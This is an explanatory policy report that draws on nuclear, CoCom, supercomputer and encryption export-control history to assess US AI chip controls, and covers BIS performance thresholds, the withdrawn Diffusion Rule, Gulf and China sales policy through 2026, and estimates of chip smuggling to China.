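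The main failure of the supply controls was that they did not stop the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that marketed the three partners' enrichment services (Nuclear Engineering International, *Tracking the technology*). He took centrifuge designs and supplier names back to Pakistan. Pakistani agents then ordered parts from European firms, often choosing items that were not on any control list.

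Khan later became a supplier. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the spread of centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network ordered components from a workshop in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television four months later.

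In *Beyond Nonproliferation* (2001), Ellis warned that traditional controls could slow some programmes or make them more expensive, but largely missed "secondary" suppliers such as North Korea. In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Braun and Chyba described clandestine networks that had begun to support one another, and argued that policy must address demand as well as supply.

Libya had bought a nuclear weapon design and equipment for an enrichment plant. When it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it still had no working plant. Most of the hardware had got past export controls, but Libya lacked an organisation that could use it.

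### Pressure from the superpowers

Both superpowers initially shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China in the 1950s, and soon afterwards they worked together to create the IAEA, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

Coe and Vaynman explain the change with a game-theoretic model in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Each superpower had learned that a nuclear-armed ally is harder to lead. But coercing an ally is difficult, and a superpower that does so alone leaves its rival free to arm the rival's own allies. Each will therefore enforce the rules only if the other does too. Even together, the superpowers do not have the means to coerce every state, so the regime depends on most states finding the treaty's bargain acceptable. States accept it partly because they expect the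 superpowers to keep neighbouring states from getting the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman checked the model against the history of the treaty negotiations and a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He argues that nuclear parity forced the superpowers to accept the status quo, and that they put larger strategic aims ahead of nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted. For example, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside "for the time being".

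Other research credits American pressure. Bell (2023) cites case studies in which the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) explains why sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that depend on the United States are deterred before they start, so Washington mostly imposes sanctions on governments that have already decided to bear them. This is the best evidence for prevention in the nuclear record, but it concerns everything the suppliers could threaten to take away, which went well beyond centrifuge parts.

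The argument for chip controls depends on five conditions. The nuclear regime has always met one of them, dependence on a controlled input, because nobody can build a bomb without fissile material. The leading suppliers acted together from the 1970s, though with lapses. Inspectors could check declared sites but missed secret ones, and centrifuges and the Khan network provided other ways to get fissile material. The delay from these controls was worthwhile because the United States used the time to pressure governments or offer them protection.

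The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the cooperation that the nuclear regime depended on. Chip controls have never had that cooperation.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer precedent for US chip policy, because its members used it to hold back a rival bloc. The United States and its West European allies created it in 1949 and ran it from Paris without a treaty. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and each government enforced them through its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto the sale.

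The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in computing. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. A 1985 US intelligence paper estimated the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years, down from ten to twelve in the mid-1970s, and attributed the narrowing to Soviet purchases and theft of Western technology. The paper argued for tighter controls, so its figures warrant some caution. Central planning would have slowed Soviet computing anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated its effect from CoCom's. At most, the evidence shows that CoCom contributed to a delay and made the Soviet Union pay for an elaborate system of smuggling and espionage.

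CoCom's members often disagreed about how much trade to give up. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used US technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration lifted the ban within months.

Enforcement was another weakness. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Smoother propellers make less noise, and the US Navy relied on noise to track Soviet submarines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the electronic controllers. Both companies falsely told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type that they were free to sell.

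CoCom had no inspectors who could enter the shipyard. It learned of the sale in 1985 from a letter by an employee of the trading company involved. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. After the affair became public in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Congress passed sanctions against the companies in 1988, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement.

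It is harder to establish how much damage the violation did than to show that it happened. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and a US Navy spy ring had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian police also found that firms in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union comparable machine tools since the 1970s.

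CoCom partly met the condition of dependence, because Soviet industry needed Western electronics and precision tools but could make adequate versions of much else. Its members acted together most of the time. They could not check on goods after delivery, and Moscow could also obtain controlled technology through espionage and trade through neutral countries. It is less clear whether the delay was worth its cost. NATO planned to offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons, so a lead of even a few years had military value. But a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that export controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985 alone.

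After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members no longer had a common adversary, and they dissolved CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's exports. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) notes that the United States also relaxed its own controls after the Cold War so that US firms could keep their share of world markets.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

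Controls on computers were among the first to be loosened. US officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export machines above a certain level. In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers, each with its own limits. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

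| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months, as officials followed the market. Manufacturers were building powerful machines from the same mass-produced processors used in office computers, and buyers could link several small machines to do the work of a large one. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a machine that US export rules treated as a supercomputer.

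Seymour Goodman and colleagues, who advised the US government on these rules in 1995, argued that a sensible threshold must be higher than the performance a determined buyer can obtain anyway and lower than the performance needed for important military work. Once ordinary computers can do that work, no threshold meets both requirements. This had largely happened already for nuclear weapons, since US scientists had designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with computers far weaker than a 1990s desktop.

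Refusals also encouraged countries to develop substitutes. In the late 1980s the United States declined to sell India a powerful Cray supercomputer and offered a smaller one for supervised use in weather forecasting. India set up its own development centre in 1988 and by 1991 had built a parallel computer from commercial processors.

Export controls based on who the buyer was worked little better than those based on the computer itself. The 1995 rules set a lower limit for military buyers but left exporters to judge which buyers were military. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to one of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence. IBM computers reached the other laboratory, and IBM's Russian subsidiary paid $8.5 million in penalties.

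The suppliers were few at first, chiefly the United States and Japan, and they acted together. The other four conditions failed or weakened over the decade. Military users could manage with less than a supercomputer, sellers often did not know their customers, and equivalent machines spread through ordinary trade. By the end, the controls mainly added paperwork and some inconvenience, which was too little to justify the lost sales.

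Designing a given bomb takes a fixed amount of computation, but the amount needed to train a leading AI model keeps rising. The record of supercomputer export controls is therefore weaker evidence against AI controls that aim only to keep a rival behind the frontier.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A good system is stronger when its key is longer, because each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. For much of the 1990s, US companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Many companies therefore sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary workstations.

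By then strong encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread over the internet to other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. The rules covered software on a disk but not the same code printed on paper, so in 1997 supporters legally exported a later version as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

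Export controls on machines can work even if some get through, because each additional machine has to be built in a factory, whereas one copy of a program can supply everyone. The US government also had no monopoly on encryption, since mathematicians had published the main methods and any competent programmer could use them. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

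The government gave way on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. It also permitted longer keys, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Publishers of open-source encryption code only had to notify the government. US firms had lobbied hard against the controls because they feared losing customers to foreign competitors, and federal judges had begun to rule that source code was speech under the First Amendment.

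None of the first four conditions held for encryption. The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, because most people used whatever encryption their browser included. US intelligence agencies could presumably intercept communications more easily for some years as a result.

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have generally fared far worse than those on physical goods. Model weights are a partial exception. A programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but producing a frontier model's weights requires the chips to train it. A government therefore has weights to protect until the first copy leaks.

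The encryption controls also weakened security long after the law stopped requiring weak export keys, because many web servers continued to support them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using those keys and then break the encryption, which put Americans at risk along with everyone else.

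## How the rules decide which chips need a licence and who gets one

In the 1990s, US officials classified supercomputers by a single measure of speed. BIS now classifies AI chips in much the same way, but it uses two measures and examines the buyer much more closely.

### Measuring the chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows, added up over all the processing units on a chip:

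TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in running an AI model. The 2 in the formula is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. In practice, an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

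Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is much the same whichever format the exporter picks. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speeds their chips reach by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count these.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the same figure for the H200, which has the same processor and more memory.

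The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards this area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS set these thresholds in October 2023. A chip that meets both conditions in any row belongs to that class:

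| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100 far exceeds the threshold for class 3A090.a. The weaker class, 3A090.b, covers chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could sell these chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

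BIS added the density test because a limit on TPP alone is easy to get round with smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia split the H100's design into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four instead of one H100. But their density would still be 19.4, so they would stay in class 3A090.a. To fall outside 3A090.a at that density, a chip would need a TPP below 1,600 and a die of about 82 square millimetres. The customer would need ten of these chips to match one H100, plus the equipment to connect them.

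### Chips built just under the line

Manufacturers can see from any published limit what they may still sell, and Nvidia has designed products for each version of the rules. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a processing limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the processing limit and just met the connection threshold, so the company sold China the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains, and the A800 came under control. Nvidia also cut the TPP of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, to about 4,700 for Chinese buyers.

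The best-known example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the 2023 thresholds. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists a then-rumoured speed of 148 trillion operations per second, which proved right. At 16 bits, that gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the start of the table's third row at 2,400. Because the TPP is above 1,600, the density rows matter too. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down the H100's processor, so the die is the same size and the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, compared with the nearest limit of 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, noticed at once that Nvidia had placed the chip right at the limits on both measures.

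The density test made the H20 wasteful to produce. Nvidia used a full-size H100 die to deliver 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. A die of about 120 square millimetres could have matched that performance, but it would have been dense enough to need a licence.

Neither measure accounts for memory, however. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and there the H20 is far behind the H100. Tom's Hardware puts it at 3.3 to 6.7 times slower in AI workloads. But a chip running a finished language model has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 runs models about 20 per cent faster than the H100, which was already banned from sale to China. Developers now also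 run models in order to improve them, by training them on large numbers of the models' own attempts at a task.

BIS can add a limit on memory, and has done so in later decisions. That would catch the H20, but designers could then build chips that fall just under the new limit. A deeper weakness is that all these limits apply to single chips, while developers train models on clusters of thousands. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that performance per dollar matters more, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Per-chip limits therefore work mainly by making computing power more expensive. They cap a buyer's total computing power only if something else limits how many chips the buyer can get.

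### Chips made abroad

BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The rule subjects a foreign-made item to US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American design software and on American machines for depositing, etching or inspecting the layers of a chip. The rule can therefore reach almost any advanced AI chip, including one designed outside the United States.

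The version for AI chips also has a destination test. Since 2023 it has covered chips going to about 40 countries. It applies worldwide if a party to the sale has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That party can be a purchaser or intermediary, not only the final user.

US law still covers a controlled chip after it is built into another product, such as a server made by a Taiwanese company, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. A firm several steps down the supply chain may not know which of its parts are controlled. BIS therefore wrote a model certificate for suppliers and customers to pass to one another, and made exporters print the control codes on their invoices. Many companies had warned that the burden might lead foreign manufacturers to design their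 products without US parts.

A Chinese firm could also design its own AI chip and order it from a foreign factory by describing it as an ordinary chip. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless an approved or authorised company attests that it is not, as Arnold & Porter explain. BIS tightened this rule in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain allied countries can no longer count as "authorized". These designers, including Israeli ones, now need individual approval.

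### Who is buying

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. In 2023 it required licences for AI chips going to countries that it lists over national security (group D:1), missile technology (D:4) or an arms embargo (D:5), unless they are also in one of two groups of close partners. The list included Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Officials presumed approval for most of these countries, meaning they granted a licence unless they found a reason not to, but presumed denial for Macau and the arms-embargo countries.

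A company's address is easy to change, so BIS also looks at where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Chinese cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt needs a licence for chips that an equivalent German-owned one can buy without a licence, and BIS presumes denial. The agency added this test after learning from public reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In November 2026 it said that the test had always covered sales in which such a company buys the chips, even if they go to somebody else. Holland & Knight call this an "expansive" clarification, and BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

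The Entity List applies restrictions to organisations by name. In October 2023, BIS added 13 organisations for their work on AI and chips, and restricted factories anywhere in the world from making chips for them. A listed organisation can try to avoid these restrictions by setting up a new company, so in September 2025 BIS extended them to firms at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS then suspended the extension as part of a trade truce with China, from 10 November 2025 until a planned end date of 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

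BIS vets some companies in advance as "validated end users", and exporters can ship them specified items without a licence for each sale. Some plants in China have this status, including one belonging to Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main US competitor. In 2023, BIS reworded the approvals for these plants so they would not cover AI chips.

### The plan to allocate chips worldwide

These rules left most of the world free to buy chips without limit. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (also called the AI Diffusion Framework), the most comprehensive attempt to decide how many chips each country could have. It required a licence for exports worldwide, with exceptions and quotas that depended on which of three tiers a country was in.

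The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists these as Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under arms embargoes. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

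A licence exception covered companies based in the allied countries, so a German carmaker, for example, could have bought 5,000 H100s without applying for a licence and without a cap.

An Indian cloud company would have faced tighter limits. It could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. An order for 20,000 H100s, or 317 million TPP, would have needed one. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval, but only until India reached its national cap. The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, so this order alone would have used two-fifths of it. India could have doubled its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

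The Indian company could instead have become a "national" validated end user. It could then have built data centres in India up to a separate limit, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. In return, it would have had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and report regularly to BIS.

A Chinese AI company would have faced a presumption of denial, and so would its subsidiary in Germany.

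The most generous terms went to large cloud companies from the United States and its allies. They could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. Each had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in India, more than India's entire standard cap. The rules allowed this deliberately, because the chips would have remained under the control of a company answerable to the US government.

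Governments and companies objected to different parts of the rule. The European Commission complained that it split the EU's single market, since 17 of the 27 member states were in the middle tier. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts large US forces, objected to ranking below Ireland, which is neutral. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft was well placed to become a universal validated end user, but it still asked the new administration to drop the caps on friendly countries because it expected the caps to push them toward Chinese suppliers.

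BIS adopted much of this criticism when it announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to announce investment deals, several of which depended on large shipments of chips to the Gulf.

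The complaint about status was fair, and BIS could have met it by moving a few countries up a tier. The fixed caps were harder to defend because they required officials to predict three years of demand in a market that was changing every few months. But the framework addressed a real problem, since a smuggler can order through any country where no licence is required. BIS had no replacement ready in May 2025 and went back to enforcing the 2023 requirements. The framework's rules stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, during which exporters had to rely on a press release to know they could ignore them.

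### Deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate country by country. In May 2025 it agreed a framework on AI with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the UAE government and certain companies would receive AI chips, and the UAE committed to matching investments in data centres and other AI infrastructure in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

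BIS amended its regulations in July 2026 to move the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into a group of close partners, citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the change would open a wide range of sensitive technology to the Emirati government, including equipment for oil and gas production.

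For AI chips the change was narrower than the headline suggests. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that sales to the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
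- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

By about April 2027, the two Emirati firms must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Other companies can apply too. BIS is supposed to decide within 30 days, based on their compliance record and US national security interests.

This arrangement resembles the Diffusion Framework's system of validated end users, in that it approves trusted companies by name and gives priority to US cloud firms. The main difference is that the conditions for access are negotiable. Under the framework, an Emirati company could have read the security standards in the Federal Register and tried to meet them. The 2025 deal also depended on investment, which has no bearing on whether chips will be diverted. This is the strategy of leverage that Winter-Levy described, and it gives other governments a reason to hold out for their own terms.

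### Export promotion and priority for US buyers

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of US companies can propose complete packages of chips, models, security and applications for foreign customers, and the government provides loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for the packages it selects. The programme makes it easier for friendly countries to pay for American AI, but the packages must still comply with export controls, including licence requirements.

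Some members of Congress worried that foreign sales would leave American developers short of chips. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, saying that the company already served US customers first, and Congress left the proposal out of the final bill that December.

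### H20 and H200 sales to China

US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed three times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence for export to China because of its fast memory and connections. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. IFP reports that Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

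On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent cut for the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X (JD Supra, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by changing the standard of review, not the thresholds. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, so BIS evidently set the limit to fit products it had already decided to allow. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it.

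To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the exporter has to satisfy several conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for US customers.
- Total shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
- The chips will not go to military users or for military purposes.
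- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the application lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The supply conditions do much of what the GAIN AI Act would have done, though an agency can drop them more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The cap of half of US sales still allows large exports. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s to US customers, it may sell 500,000 to China, which is ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed India over three years.

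The policy covers only chips exported from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Chips made in Taiwan qualify only if they pass through US territory. BIS can therefore review a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shenzhen case by case, but it still presumes denial if the same company wants them for its data centre in Malaysia. The distinction would make sense if the main worry were diversion through third countries, but it is odd if the worry is what Chinese developers can do with the chips.

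Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". IFP opposed the sales and expected them to shrink the US lead in computing power. The two positions reflect the different aims of the October 2023 rule, which was meant to keep chips of this class from Chinese developers, and the January 2026 policy, which treats those developers as customers worth retaining.

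### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It restricted some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and formally removed the Diffusion Framework's tiers, its licence exceptions for allies and small orders, and its validated end user programme for data centres. The older, general validated end user programme and the foreign direct product rule remain in force.

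Exports to about 40 countries needed a licence before this rule added Malaysia and four others, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The table shows how the rules apply when a buyer not on the Entity List buys H100-class chips.

| Buyer | Licence requirement |
|---|---|
| German-owned company in Germany | None |
| Company in Egypt or most of the other 40 or so listed countries, with no parent in an arms-embargo country | Licence, with approval presumed under the 2023 policy |
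| Company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, case by case; none for US-owned companies, subject to monthly reports |
| Company in the UAE | Licence, unless the recipient and all end users are on the approved list |
| Company in China | Licence, with denial presumed, except for case-by-case review of H200-class and weaker chips shipped from the United States |
| Chinese-owned company anywhere else | Licence, with denial presumed |
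| Data centre anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies | Licence, case by case |

For the five new countries, officials weigh the particular sale and how well the country's government enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A German buyer that needs no licence today would need one if Germany joined the list.

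## Checking that chips stay with the licensed buyer

A licence records where a chip is supposed to go but doesn't keep it there. A buyer who plans to resell to China can name a false end user on the application, and many sales never involve an application. Before November 2026, for example, most companies in Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence. Tao Burga of IFP explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Ansari (2026) likewise writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume somebody can check on users after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

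Smugglers mostly use two routes, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some set up shell companies that buy small lots from resellers in third countries. Others run real cloud companies that buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so vendors there can advertise them openly.

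### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers listed the unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They then drew a random value for each from a plausible range, calculated a total, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible totals. The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

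The research group Epoch AI later tried to measure the flow from both ends in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. On the export side, Epoch AI adds up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and gets almost 300,000 units. It then guesses that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling has come to light, with a median of about 25 per cent. The real total would then be between 1.25 and 10 times the known cases.

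On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid these vendors. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, compared with about 530,000 from the export side. The combined estimate is 660,000 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

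The agreement between the two sides is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranges this wide were almost certain to overlap. The similarity to other studies also adds little support, because an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS too. Two of the alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the list, and no court has established how many chips were sent to China in either case.

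Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold gap in servers is hard to explain that way. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington research organisation, found a consistent pattern of chip movements in six months of government records and reports that its count almost certainly understates the volume.

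Chip controls can tolerate the loss of a few hundred chips, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 14 times what it takes to train GPT-4 in a month. The damage is limited mainly because the chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and a large training run needs them in one place, or at least closely connected.

### Supermicro, Singapore and Megaspeed

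In the largest US case so far, the Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees in 2026. Prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that could not use them all, and that brokers moved most of them to China. Epoch AI points out that the indictment's only firm figure for servers that reached China is $510 million worth, all in April and May 2025. The company bought the rest too, but some of those servers may have gone elsewhere.

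Singapore is prosecuting a separate case under its own law. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports 41 charges against a Chinese executive whose two companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by the seller. The case now involves five people and six companies.

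Suspicions of diversion can go unresolved for a long time, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

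The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. They were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

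A listing does not require proof of a crime. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the stated reason for listing the company was the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users. US authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by then. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country.

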